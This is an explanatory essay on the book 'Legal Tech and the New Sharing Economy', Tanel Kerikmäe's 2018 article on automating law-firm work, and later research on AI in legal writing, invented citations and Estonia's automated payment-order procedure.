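# "Legal Tech and the New Sharing Economy" (2020), Tanel Kerikmäe on legal technology, and AI in legal practice

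## The 2020 book and Kerikmäe's own work on legal technology

*Legal Tech and the New Sharing Economy* (2020) is a collection of essays in which legal scholars examine online platforms, artificial intelligence (AI), blockchain and the handling of personal data. Its editors are Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci, Nikolaus Forgó, Toshiyuki Kono, Shinto Teramoto and Erik P. M. Vermeulen. Springer published the e-book on 13 December 2019 and the hardback on 2 January 2020. The book has thirteen chapters, made up of an introduction and twelve more in four parts. Some listings show fourteen because they include a correction notice.

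Tanel Kerikmäe, Thomas Hoffmann and Archil Chochia published *Legal Technology for Law Firms* (2018), an article on legal automation, nineteen months before *Legal Tech and the New Sharing Economy* came out. All three were then legal scholars at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. None of them edited the book or wrote a chapter in it. The two works share a theme, but a statement in one is not evidence of what the other's authors believe.

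Legal tech is technology that assists or replaces lawyers in their work, with or without AI. Examples include programs that fill in standard contracts and programs that search case law. The sharing economy is trade in temporary access to rooms, cars, skills and other underused assets. People usually arrange this trade through a platform, an online service that matches buyers and sellers and sets the terms of their deals. Examples include Airbnb for rooms and Uber for car journeys.

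The book covers legal tech less than its title suggests. Only one chapter, on teaching lawyers to write computer code, is mainly about lawyers' own work. Most of the others discuss how the law should respond to a new technology.

### The editors' claim

Three of the five editors wrote the introduction. In it Corrales Compagnucci, Kono and Teramoto (2024), in *Legal Aspects of Decentralized and Platform-Driven Economies*, hold that access is replacing ownership: people increasingly pay to use a thing for a while and do not buy it. (The year 2024 belongs to the free online copy. The text itself dates from 2019.)

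They distinguish two ways of doing this business. In one, individuals own the assets and share them with each other, as when someone lets a spare room through Airbnb or a parking space through JustPark. In the other, a company owns the assets and lends them out. Their main examples of this are the car fleets Zipcar and Car2Go. Avis, a car-rental company, owned Zipcar by then, and apart from the app, this second model is hard to distinguish from ordinary short-term rental.

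The editors also write that companies now rely more and more on data and algorithms and rent their computing power from cloud providers as needed. Some use blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly so that no single party controls it. The editors conclude that legal concepts must expand to cover these arrangements, and they call for a "more forward-thinking and flexible regulatory structure".

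As evidence of scale, the editors cite a 2015 projection by PricewaterhouseCoopers that the sharing economy's global revenue would grow from $15 billion to $335 billion by 2025. The projection comes from a consultancy that advises businesses, and it has no bearing on whether existing law copes badly. The editors also don't say in the introduction what a flexible rule would look like or who would lose by it. They leave that to the individual chapters, some of which favor stricter rules. The two chapters on health records, for instance, support patients' control over their data, which means firmer limits on what governments and companies may do.

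### The four parts

The introduction and one of the health-data chapters are free to read in full. This account of the other eleven chapters relies on abstracts and the editors' summaries. For four of them, only the summaries were used: Yuichiro Watanabe on home-sharing, Craig Calcaterra and Wulf Kaal on online reputation, Gyooho Lee on blockchain in Korea, and Steven Van Uytsel and Danilo Vasconcellos Vargas on self-driving cars. An abstract usually gives the conclusion without the reasoning, so the eleven chapters may contain better arguments than their summaries suggest.

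Part I is about platforms and the sharing economy. Annelise Riles considers how scholars and officials can work together across borders, using Meridian 180, an online forum for policy ideas that dates from 2011, as her example. Watanabe reviews Japan's national law on home-sharing. In *Sharing City Seoul and the Future of City Governance*, Gussen (2020) studies Seoul's sharing-economy policies, which he says have already informed those of New York and Amsterdam.

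Gussen's bold history, as the editors summarise it, is that people first cooperated in loose networks, rising population density pushed them into hierarchies, and digital technology now lets them return to networks at the scale of a modern city. He wants the division of powers between national, state and city government reassessed. He also expects cities to become independent international actors with their own legal personality, but one city's experience is thin support for such a large constitutional prediction.

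Part II covers personal data and the legal status of algorithms. Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg asks whether the law needs a "digital person", her name for a legal category of algorithms that could hold rights and duties. The other two chapters are about medical records.

Meszaros, Ho and Corrales Compagnucci (2024), in *Nudging Consent & the New Opt-Out System*, look at how England's National Health Service (NHS) reuses patients' records for research and planning. The records are available for this unless the patient objects. Until May 2018 patients could object in two ways:

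- A type 1 opt-out kept the record inside the family doctor's practice, except where the patient's own care required sharing it.
- A type 2 opt-out let the record travel to NHS Digital, the service's central data body, but barred NHS Digital from passing confidential information on for other purposes.

In May 2018 the government replaced type 2 with a "national data opt-out". It also stopped advertising type 1 and planned to abolish it in 2020.

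According to Meszaros and his co-authors, little changed except the presentation. Under the new system, as under type 2, the health service can still share records after replacing names and patient numbers with a code, whatever the patient has chosen, although anyone with the key to the code can re-identify the patient. The leaflets begin with the benefits of sharing data and say that patients who are content need do nothing. Meszaros and his co-authors draw on nudge theory, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on how the arrangement of choices steers people, particularly the finding that people tend to stay with a default. They ask whether dropping type 1 amounts to "hard paternalism", in which the state removes a choice instead of steering it, and conclude that the option should stay.

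Public trust was already low. The government had cancelled an earlier plan for a central database, care.data, after failing to consult the public properly. The data-protection regulator had also found that a London hospital trust broke the law when it gave 1.6 million patients' details to Google's AI company DeepMind for a kidney-disease app.

The chapter's figures are consistent with its argument but don't prove it. In March 2018, about 1.4 million people, or 2.42% of the population, had a type 2 opt-out. A year later, 1.6 million, or 2.74%, had the national opt-out. Nearly everyone stayed with the default, but the figures don't distinguish patients who approved of sharing from those who had never heard of the choice. Type 1, the option the government stopped advertising, was more popular than type 2 in March 2018, with 1.85 million users.

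Meszaros and colleagues give too much weight to a comparison with organ donation. They cite a donation figure of 99% in countries with an opt-out rule, such as Austria, and 4.35% in Denmark, where people must opt in. But opt-out countries count everyone who has not objected as a donor, so the 99% measures how few people object and is little evidence of how many organs reach patients.

Danuta Mendelson's chapter, *National Electronic Health Record Systems and Consent to Processing of Health Data* (2020), compares Australia's national scheme, My Health Record, with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, consent to the use of health data must be informed and specific to each purpose. She describes the Australian scheme as effectively non-consensual and suggests that this may be one reason why the European Commission has not certified Australia's data protection as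 adequate. Her notes cite a news report that more than 2.5 million Australians had opted out by February 2019, which is roughly one person in ten and several times the English share. The schemes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that many people will leave a default they distrust.

Part III covers blockchain and code. In *Legal Education in a Digital Age*, first circulated as a preprint in 2018, Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen (2020) describe a coding course for lawyers and argue that future lawyers will be "transaction engineers" who help to design digital systems. Calcaterra and Kaal propose a decentralised network that would record people's reputations so that strangers can trust each other online. The editors' summary of that chapter lists many benefits the network "will" bring but mentions no trial of it. Lee discusses two narrower problems. One is a conflict between the owner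 of a trade secret and the owner of the copyright in open-source software, the freely shared code that blockchain systems are built on. The other is how to prove that an electronic apostille, a certificate that lets one country's public documents count in another, is genuine.

Two of the three chapters in Part IV concern self-driving cars, Teramoto's *Lawyers' Views on Autonomous Driving* (2020) and one by Van Uytsel and Vargas. The book's last chapter, Hoeren's *The New EU Directive on the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2020), is only loosely connected to the rest. It explains a 2016 directive that EU countries had to write into national law by June 2018, with special attention to the liability of producers. According to the editors' summary, the directive differs from earlier German law in how it defines a trade secret and how far it permits reverse engineering, which means taking a product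 apart to learn how it works. Hoeren advises companies to take concrete steps to protect their secrets, extend non-disclosure agreements, and plan for competitors who may now lawfully take their products apart.

### Kerikmäe and the 2018 article

Kerikmäe was a professor of law who directed the Department of Law at Tallinn University of Technology. He died unexpectedly on 1 August 2025, two weeks before his fifty-sixth birthday. Ho Chi Minh City University of Law, which made him an honorary professor in 2019, gives his birthplace as Tartu, Estonia, in its *In Memoriam* (2025).

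His colleague Katrin Nyman-Metcalf traces his career in *In memoriam* (2025). He began with the legal problems of a state rebuilding itself after Soviet occupation, such as the return of property, and then moved to European law. His textbook on EU law was on the desks of most Estonian government officials in the early 2000s. In his 2009 doctoral thesis, he asked how a country can be a good member of the EU and still stand up for its own convictions about the rule of law. He later turned to technology, and when he died he was working on algorithms for resolving disputes, the risk of bias in such systems, and automation as a way to give more people access to justice. His university, TalTech, chose Chochia to succeed him as director for five years from 1 February 2026.

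Kerikmäe and Addi Rull edited *The Future of Law and eTechnologies* (2016). Nyman-Metcalf co-wrote a chapter in it on contracts that software carries out automatically, and the 2018 article draws on that chapter.

The *Croatian International Relations Review* published the article by Kerikmäe and colleagues on 7 May 2018 as a review article. In it they argue that much of the work law firms bill by the hour is data processing that software could do. They rely on other people's work: two existing classifications of legal software, studies of how the public looks for legal help online, market estimates from an American law review, and descriptions of products then on sale. They did not run an experiment to test their argument, survey lawyers, or try out any product.

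The article lists tasks that computers can perform "already today", such as ordering legal sources by rank and sorting hard cases from easy ones, and credits the list to an earlier work that Kerikmäe co-wrote. Some pages later it gives nearly the same list as things computers *could* do, and credits it to two American authors, Paul Lippe and Daniel Martin Katz. Neither version comes with a test of any program. The article is a good guide to what lawyers and software companies expected around 2017, but it is unreliable on how well the software worked.

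The authors use terms more carefully than much of the writing they review. They define "weak AI" as software that performs particular tasks without general human-like understanding, and they say it is the only kind of AI in legal software. They think even weak AI is rarer than the advertising suggests, because many legal tools only carry out calculations and have nothing intelligent about them. They end by warning against selling every digital product as AI. Legal tech therefore needs a definition that does not depend on AI.

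Both the article and the book predate the general use of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write, summarise and answer questions. The web references in the book's introduction date from June 2019. According to an account of work by Peter Wahlgren, a professor of legal informatics in Stockholm, published by the Swedish research foundation Torsten Söderbergs Stiftelse (2024), the EU's proposal for an AI law in 2021 and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in 2022 moved AI in law from speculation to daily practice. Of the AI products they discuss, Kerikmäe, Hoffmann and Chochia look most closely at IBM's Watson and ROSS, a legal research tool that ran on Watson. They treat drafting documents and searching for legal sources as jobs for separate kinds of software, whereas a single large language model can now attempt both.

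## Automating the work of law firms

Kerikmäe and colleagues expected technology to transform law firms only in combination with clients' demand for more legal work for less money and the opening of legal markets to competitors who are not lawyers. These three drivers come from Richard Susskind, who writes about the future of the legal profession, and they still fit. In a mid-2024 survey answered by 26 professional bodies and reported by the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE, 2026), sixteen said that firms struggle to offer cheaper services and stay profitable, thirteen reported difficulty in adopting new technology, and nine reported growing competition from unregulated providers. Estonia's bar reported the last two problems but not the first.

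### Two ways of sorting legal tech

Kerikmäe and his co-authors borrow two classifications. Praduroux, de Paiva and di Caro drew up the first in 2016 and divided legal tech into eight kinds:

- networks through which lawyers refer and outsource work to each other
- programs that assemble contracts and other standard documents
- practice management, meaning software for calendars, case files and bills
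- search engines for legal research
- predictive analytics, which uses data on past lawsuits to forecast new ones
- electronic discovery, the search for emails and files that a party must hand over in a lawsuit
- online dispute resolution, which settles quarrels outside court
- encryption and other data security

Rackwitz and Corveleyn, who founded the company TPR Legal, published the second classification in 2017. Their matrix sorts providers into four groups by what they supply. "Platform" providers give people access to legal services, "network" providers supply temporary lawyers or managed teams, "software" providers sell programs that do legal tasks, and "know-how" providers sell legal information. Kerikmäe and colleagues prefer the matrix because it sorts by function, but they list the document companies LegalZoom and Rocket Lawyer under both "platform" and "software", so the categories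 overlap.

Legal research, electronic discovery and document generation were the most profitable branches of legal tech in 2018. The supporting figures come from the American law professors John McGinnis and Russell Pearce, who put the world market for machine-assisted discovery at $3.6 billion in 2010 and expected it to reach $9.9 billion by 2017. They also reported that people used LegalZoom to form more than a fifth of California's new limited liability companies in 2011.

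Kerikmäe and colleagues conclude that machines could already do five jobs well enough: discovery, legal search, document generation, writing briefs and memoranda, and prediction. A few pages earlier, however, they write that software was not yet advanced enough to take over legal writing. These statements can't both be right, because a brief is legal writing. The more cautious one probably described the software of 2018 better.

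Kerikmäe and colleagues first give three reasons, taken from McGinnis and Pearce, why nothing like Amazon or eBay had appeared in law. Machines would not speak in court for the foreseeable future, they worked badly in specialised fields where the law changes fast, and they could not form the emotional bond that a lawyer needs to talk a reluctant client into a sensible decision. These are good reasons to think that some lawyers will keep their work, but they don't explain why software had not spread widely through routine work, which involves no advocacy and little persuasion.

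Kerikmäe and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of legal technology to the firms themselves. They say the traditional business still paid well, older partners with little grasp of digital technology ran strict hierarchies, and the profession gained from keeping the law opaque. They offer no data for this explanation, and profit can't be the only reason. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work in public defense in the United States, which doesn't depend on selling hours to clients. Like McGinnis and Pearce, the interviewees thought courtroom work suits AI least, and they saw the most promise in sorting digital evidence. But cost, restrictive office rules, worries about confidentiality and poor tools had slowed their adoption of AI too.

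### The billable hour

The billable hour, the practice of charging clients for the time lawyers spend, discourages firms from working faster. In a hypothetical contract review, a firm works ten hours at €200 an hour and earns €2,000. If a new tool cuts the job to six hours, the firm earns €1,200 at the same rate. If it charges a fixed fee of €1,600 instead, the client saves €400 and the firm earns about €267 for each hour worked.

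The firm loses €800 under hourly billing only if the four spare hours go unsold. A firm with other clients waiting can bill those hours to them and still take in €2,000. The example also ignores the price of the tool. Competition could push the €1,600 fee down, since a rival with the same tool could charge €1,300 and still earn about €217 an hour, more than the old rate. How much of the saving reaches clients therefore depends on how easily they can switch firms. TalTech reported that Kerikmäe later warned at a university seminar that AI could threaten hourly billing, and that he named the legal tech divisions of Deloitte, PwC and Ernst & Young as competitors to traditional firms.

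By 2026 most lawyers had access to AI tools. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* (2026) reports a survey of 200 professionals in law firms and company legal departments. More than 80% of legal teams had broad access to AI, but less than a third were very confident in using it for legal work. The survey comes from Factor, a company that trains lawyers to use AI and so has an interest in the finding of low confidence. A Law360 Pulse survey, cited in Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), found that 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms during the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. These surveys don't measure how firms charge, and a firm can give every lawyer an AI assistant and still bill by the hour.

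### Legal writing and research since 2018

The best evidence on whether software can now take over legal writing comes from randomised trials, nearly all with law students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first trial, which tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with 59 students. The students worked much faster with AI, but their work improved only slightly and unevenly.

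Newer tools did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave 127 law students six tasks, such as writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing the complaint that opens a lawsuit. Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. O1-preview is a model that works through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI is a legal tool that looks up sources and bases its answers on them.

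Quality rose on four of the six tasks. In the March 2025 draft, summarised in Bob Ambrogi's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (LawNext, 2025), the gains were about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent. Students also saved time on five tasks, up to 28% with o1-preview and up to 37% with Vincent. The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks. Speed alone can't account for the top of that range, since someone who needs 37% less time can do only about 59% more work in the same period.

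The improvement was mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. According to the draft, the work done with o1-preview contained eleven hallucinations (false statements or invented sources that an AI system presents as real), and the work done with Vincent contained three. Two law firms helped pay for the trial, while OpenAI and Vincent's owner gave free access to their products but no money.

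Quality did not improve on the one task that involved a business deal, drafting a non-disclosure agreement. This is odd because legal tech had automated contracts before other kinds of writing. The result was soon outdated as a guide to what AI could do. In a test on tasks from practising lawyers, reported in LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), AI tools produced in seconds what took people nearly 13 minutes.

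In 2026, four Minnesota professors tested whether lawyers who rely on AI stop understanding the law, using about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the experiment. The students had 75 minutes to summarize the rule in an unfamiliar area of property law from five sources, and half of them could use AI. All of them then answered questions on the law and wrote a memo applying it to a client's case, both without AI. Finally, they all had 20 minutes to revise the memo with AI.

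The professors had expected early use of AI to weaken understanding, but it did not. The AI group's summaries were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and the same students also did better on the client's case, which everyone worked on without AI. In the revision, weak memos improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four professors, told Law360 for *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that fatigue and time pressure may have played a part. The experiment lasted only a few hours, so it can't show how years of reliance on AI would affect young lawyers.

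How a tool presents its answers also matters. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt cases in which the defendant never responded. Their assistant linked each recommendation to highlighted passages in the case file for quick checking. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Worledge and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and others with 206 students, in which AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

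AI also does well without human help. Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT, three specialised legal products and a group of lawyers. According to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four AI products matched or beat the lawyers and scored within four points of each other, so the specialised products had little advantage over a general chatbot. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, 16 law professors compared answers to 40 student questions on contract law without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, and judged 3.5% of AI answers harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues'.

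So software can now take over short, well-defined pieces of legal writing. The models in these trials are a year or more behind those of late 2026, so the results probably understate what AI can do now. A full court brief is harder. Hicks describes tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that were no longer valid precedent. Mistakes like these can pass for ordinary legal writing. A citator, a service that records whether courts have since overturned a case, can flag the outdated decisions, but spotting a needless concession or a dropped argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

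### Invented citations

The best-known failure of AI in law is citing a case that doesn't exist. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, along with GPT-4, on more than 200 questions. The legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still quotes in 2026. Reviewers checked whether each answer was correct and faithful to its sources, so the range covers more than invented cases. The products tested are now more than two years old.

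Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested a narrower weakness, the tendency to guess. He used the 5,314 test items from CaseHOLD, a larger collection of excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case, and the model has to choose which of five descriptions of that case the court gave. Demir added a sixth option, "none", and in 1,670 items replaced the correct description with a wrong one. Six text-writing models still chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those items. Most of the six were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest ones. The most cautious system, Jev, gives probabilities instead of text. It chose a wrong description in 30% of the altered items, but it also rejected all the descriptions in 26% of the items that had a correct one.

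Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026, when Robert interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one of them, a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up.

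The total number of cases is still rising, but more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth, though the last figure will rise as he finds more decisions. He credits better models and tools for the slowdown, and he thinks the number is small, all things considered. That is hard to judge because nobody knows how many court filings AI helped to write. Charlotin also notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he tracks only decisions that deal with AI-generated fake citations, not every fake citation.

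Demir is less hopeful. He cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not fall steadily over eight generations of ChatGPT models. Both men may be right if the improvement comes mainly from tools that look up real cases rather than from the models' memory. The errors may also be changing. Of the 2,203 matters in the database when Demir used it, 933 included a real authority cited for something it doesn't support, an error that a search for the case's name won't catch.

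Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether a second AI could do the checking. They planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs and had five models look for them. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, found 84.4% of the errors but scored only 55.0% on F1, a measure that also penalises false alarms. The two figures imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer who used it would still have a lot of reading to do. The State Bar of California has proposed adding to its rules a duty for lawyers to verify that every authority exists and is accurate.

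### The lawyers' monopoly

Kerikmäe, Hoffmann and Chochia agree with McGinnis and Pearce that machine intelligence will end lawyers' monopoly and make legal help cheaper and easier to get. But the monopoly consists of rules that reserve some legal work for licensed people, and better software doesn't change those rules. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. The decision let a new kind of provider into the regulated profession but didn't change which work is reserved for that profession.

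More pressure comes from outside the regulated profession. One sign is that nine European lawyers' associations reported unregulated competition, although they have every reason to notice such rivals. Another is that many self-represented people in Charlotin's database already use AI, without needing a regulator's approval, for work that a lawyer might have done. Hicks points out that they often do so because they can't get a lawyer, in which case AI takes no business from the profession. AI widens access to justice, as Kerikmäe and colleagues hoped, but some of these people cite nonexistent law in court.

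### Two forecasts that Kerikmäe repeated

In interviews, Kerikmäe used large numbers to press lawyers to modernise. In Research in Estonia's *Professor*, before a May 2024 conference, he said the world market for legal technology would presumably be worth "900 billion" by 2025, but gave no source or currency. The number looks far too high, since the 2018 article put discovery, one of the most profitable branches, at $9.9 billion. It may have begun as an estimate for all legal services. He added that the sum must essentially come out of the turnover of traditional legal services, so any error in it matters more.

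In a 2023 article, TalTech credited Deloitte with the other number, an estimate that the United States would lose around 100,000 lawyer positions by 2035. The estimate probably comes from a 2016 Deloitte report. Canadian Lawyer's *Associate-level work to be automated* (2016) makes clear that the report was about the United Kingdom. *Deloitte Insight*, a news report on the same analysis, puts the number of jobs with a high chance of automation within twenty years at 114,000, or 39% of the legal sector. The sector includes secretaries, who had already accounted for most of the job losses. Deloitte called the jobs "likely to be automated", which is weaker than saying that they will be lost. The sentence in the 2023 article is not in quotation marks, so the error may be the writer's rather than Kerikmäe's. In the same article, he gave the milder opinion that technology would assist lawyers and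 that those who refused to use it would fall behind.

### What lawyers should learn

Fenwick and colleagues describe a coding course based on their forecast that lawyers will become "transaction engineers". They argue that lawyers need to understand the basic concepts of code and what it can do, so that they can work on smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically) and other digital systems.

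Kerikmäe told TalTech in 2023 that lawyers must understand IT and many other areas of life, and said that his university put a technology component into every law course. In the 2018 article, he and his colleagues expect legal philosophy and comparative law to move from the edge of the curriculum to its core as machines take over routine work.

Large language models now write working code from a plain-language description. This weakens the argument that lawyers should learn to write code more than the argument that they should understand it. Someone still has to specify exactly what a smart contract should do and notice when the program does something else, because the software will execute a mistake just as it would a correct term. In the Minnesota trial, students whose memos were already good similarly needed to know when to reject the AI's changes. Some schools now want students to develop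 that judgement without AI, and Hicks reports that Berkeley's law school bars it from most coursework.

On this point Kerikmäe's advice has aged better, partly because it was vaguer. "Understand technology" can't go out of date the way a course on one programming language can. Still, coding has been useful in an unexpected way to at least one lawyer, Charlotin. He learned to code as a boy, built a database of nearly 200,000 legal citations for his doctorate at Cambridge, and now teaches what he calls coding for lawyers. He used automated extraction and tagging to help compile the list of cases invented by AI.

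## Automated legal decisions and their limits

A court has more trouble catching a mistake in its own decision when software prepared it than catching a lawyer who cites an invented case. Cecilia Magnusson Sjöberg of Stockholm University discusses automated decisions in her chapter of *Legal tech and the new sharing economy*. She reworked the chapter from an essay in a Swedish collection on people and AI. She asks whether algorithms already govern encoded law and whether the law needs a new entity, the digital person. She also asks whether justice can be administered "with the help of robots", a wording that leaves room for a human judge.

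### Law already in software

The first question was already old by 2020. Magnusson Sjöberg (2019) points out in *Legal Automation* that people have tried to automate law for decades, and that many of the early problems with decision-making systems remain. She wrote her 1992 doctoral thesis on the computerisation of Swedish state administration, and her chapter's notes cite a 2017 news item about a robot that handles income support in the town of Trelleborg.

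Estonia's payment order is a good example of encoded law because it ends in a decision that a creditor can enforce. A payment order is a court order to pay a money claim, issued by a shortened written procedure. The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* sets out the steps:

1. The creditor applies online. The claim can't exceed €8,000, including interest and other extras, and it normally has to come from a contract. The creditor briefly describes the facts and the available evidence but doesn't have to send any documents.
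2. A single department, at the Haapsalu courthouse of Pärnu County Court, handles the application. It refuses applications that don't meet the legal requirements, and the creditor can then apply again or bring an ordinary lawsuit.
3. The court sends the debtor a proposal for payment. The debtor has 15 days to object, or 30 if the proposal went abroad, and needn't give a reason.
4. If the debtor objects, the case continues as an ordinary one, unless the creditor asked for it to end there. If the debtor admits part of the debt, the court orders payment of that part.
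5. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues the payment order.

The debtor can still appeal within 15 days, or 30 if abroad, but only on narrow grounds, such as that the proposal arrived too late through no fault of the debtor or that the claim is clearly unfounded.

Accounts differ on who does the work. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) describes a procedure that court officials carry out. Their software tracks deadlines and generates and sends all the documents, which need no signature, while people check details such as the debtor's address. The University of Oxford's *Estonia* (2026) describes computer-generated orders that are "automatically issued", while people are responsible for deciding jurisdiction and making sure that documents reach the debtor. The procedure may have changed between 2022 and 2026, since the ministry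 was already planning to automate it further. In both accounts, nobody compares the creditor's claim with evidence, because the creditor doesn't have to send any.

### The robot judge story

In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia was designing a robot judge. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* repeated the story, saying that officials had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, for a system to decide claims under €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. In 2022 the ministry called the Wired article misleading and said that no such project or ambition had existed in the public sector. Terekhov (2026) still writes in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Area of Judicial Dispute Resolution* that Estonia has tested systems to resolve minor civil disputes with minimal human intervention.

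The ministry should know its own projects, but its denial is narrower than it first appears. It rejects a machine that replaces the judge in a dispute, while in the same statement it expects that the payment order procedure "could be autonomous or automatized in the future".

Kerikmäe also said that Estonia has no robot judge. He told TalTech in 2023 that the story was about payment orders, in which the decisions "had already been made" and algorithms sped up the payments. But nobody rules on the debt before the court issues a payment order, so the order itself is the decision. His examples, child benefit and parking fines, are also puzzling, because the procedure covers only private-law claims. He may have meant child maintenance and the charges of private car parks.

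He credited automation with cutting the average civil case from 156 days to 99 over five years. But in June 2026 the chief justice, Villu Kõve, reported to parliament that civil cases in the district courts had taken longer for six years in a row, reaching 129 days in 2025. Simpler procedure may save more time than better software. Kõve's report, *Ülevaade kohtukorralduse, õigusemõistmise ja seaduste ühetaolise kohaldamise kohta* (2026), compares Estonia with Ireland, which has one judge for every 28,000 people to Estonia's one for every 5,200. Irish judges decide simple cases at an oral hearing, sometimes in five minutes, and give their reasons on the spot. Kõve admits with some embarrassment that they work in shabby courthouses with worn-out equipment and still get through cases more efficiently than Estonia's digital courts.

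### What the payment order missed

The procedure's weakness became clear in consumer credit disputes. A lender must check that a borrower can afford a loan, and in a dispute the court must check that the lender did so. Judges can't do this in the payment order procedure because they see no evidence, explains Kai Härmand, head of the civil division of Harju District Court, in ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. The courts agreed to stop processing such claims for the time being. "We're just creating more debtors," Härmand said. The head of Bigbank, a lender, replied that her bank always checks borrowers and that the standard for responsible lending has risen over time.

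The effect was large. Luha, an analyst in the justice ministry's courts division, counted 47,380 payment order cases in 2024. About 22,300 of them, or 48% of the debt claims, were for consumer credit. In 2025 the total fell by roughly 16,300 to 31,120, according to the yearbook of the Estonian Courts. Ordinary civil cases rose by only about 2,300, which the Supreme Court of Estonia (2026) attributes in considerable part to consumer credit. Most of the drop in payment order cases therefore wasn't replaced by lawsuits that year. Lenders may have settled, waited or given up. If many gave up, the old procedure had been producing enforceable orders for debts that lenders weren't willing to pursue before a judge.

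Parliament had tried to write some protection into law. Since 2018, courts have not been allowed to issue a payment order for credit that costs more than the legal limit or for excessive late-payment interest under standard terms. A program can check these numbers, but whether a contract term is unfair depends on more than a number. According to an earlier finding reported in an analysis for the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026), the procedure is incompatible with the EU Court of Justice's case law unless the code is changed. No substantial change has followed.

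Human clerks with the same application forms would have missed the same unlawful loans. The fault was in what the creditor had to submit and what happened when a debtor did not respond, and automation made the fault easy to repeat thousands of times. Estonia now also has a bill on automated decisions by public authorities. The University of Tartu's law faculty objects in *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026) that the bill's explanatory memorandum gives too little attention to fundamental rights.

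### Authority and legitimacy

In their 2018 article, Kerikmäe and colleagues give a reason to keep people in legal decisions. They distinguish law as authority from law as legitimacy, and argue that authority alone gives less convincing answers as cases become harder. They don't define the two terms, but a natural reading is that law as authority binds people because the right body made the rule, while law as legitimacy deserves acceptance because of reasons that people can examine and dispute. Finding that a debtor did not object within 15 days requires little more than authority, whereas finding that a loan was irresponsible requires such reasons.

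The article's concern about secrecy comes from a 2017 essay by S. Coulson, which it quotes at length. Coulson asks which version of law will prevail when companies own the algorithms that generate legal answers, and whether clients can rely on those companies to reveal how those answers were produced. The alternative is a human professional who works with the technology and is bound by ethical rules. Coulson was writing about legal services, but the problem is worse in court, because defendants can't change judges the way clients can change providers.

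Kerikmäe, Hoffmann and Chochia also welcome automation for keeping politics and ideology out of legal decisions and making them more predictable. This is in tension with the point about legitimacy, because a rule in code still contains somebody's political choice, and the public can't see that choice if the code is secret.

By 2023 Kerikmäe was firmer, telling TalTech that AI should assist and could suggest alternatives but should not tell any human what to do. He said that AI had beaten people at predicting US Supreme Court decisions in a 2004 experiment with 628 cases. He got the details wrong. The 628 cases in that study, by Ruger, Kim, Martin and Quinn, were past decisions used to build a statistical model. The contest covered the court's next term, and the model predicted 75% of the results correctly, compared with the experts' 59%. It used a few general features of each case, such as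 which lower court it came from. Kerikmäe was right not to conclude that AI should judge, because a model can predict decisions well from such features without providing any reason that a losing party should accept.

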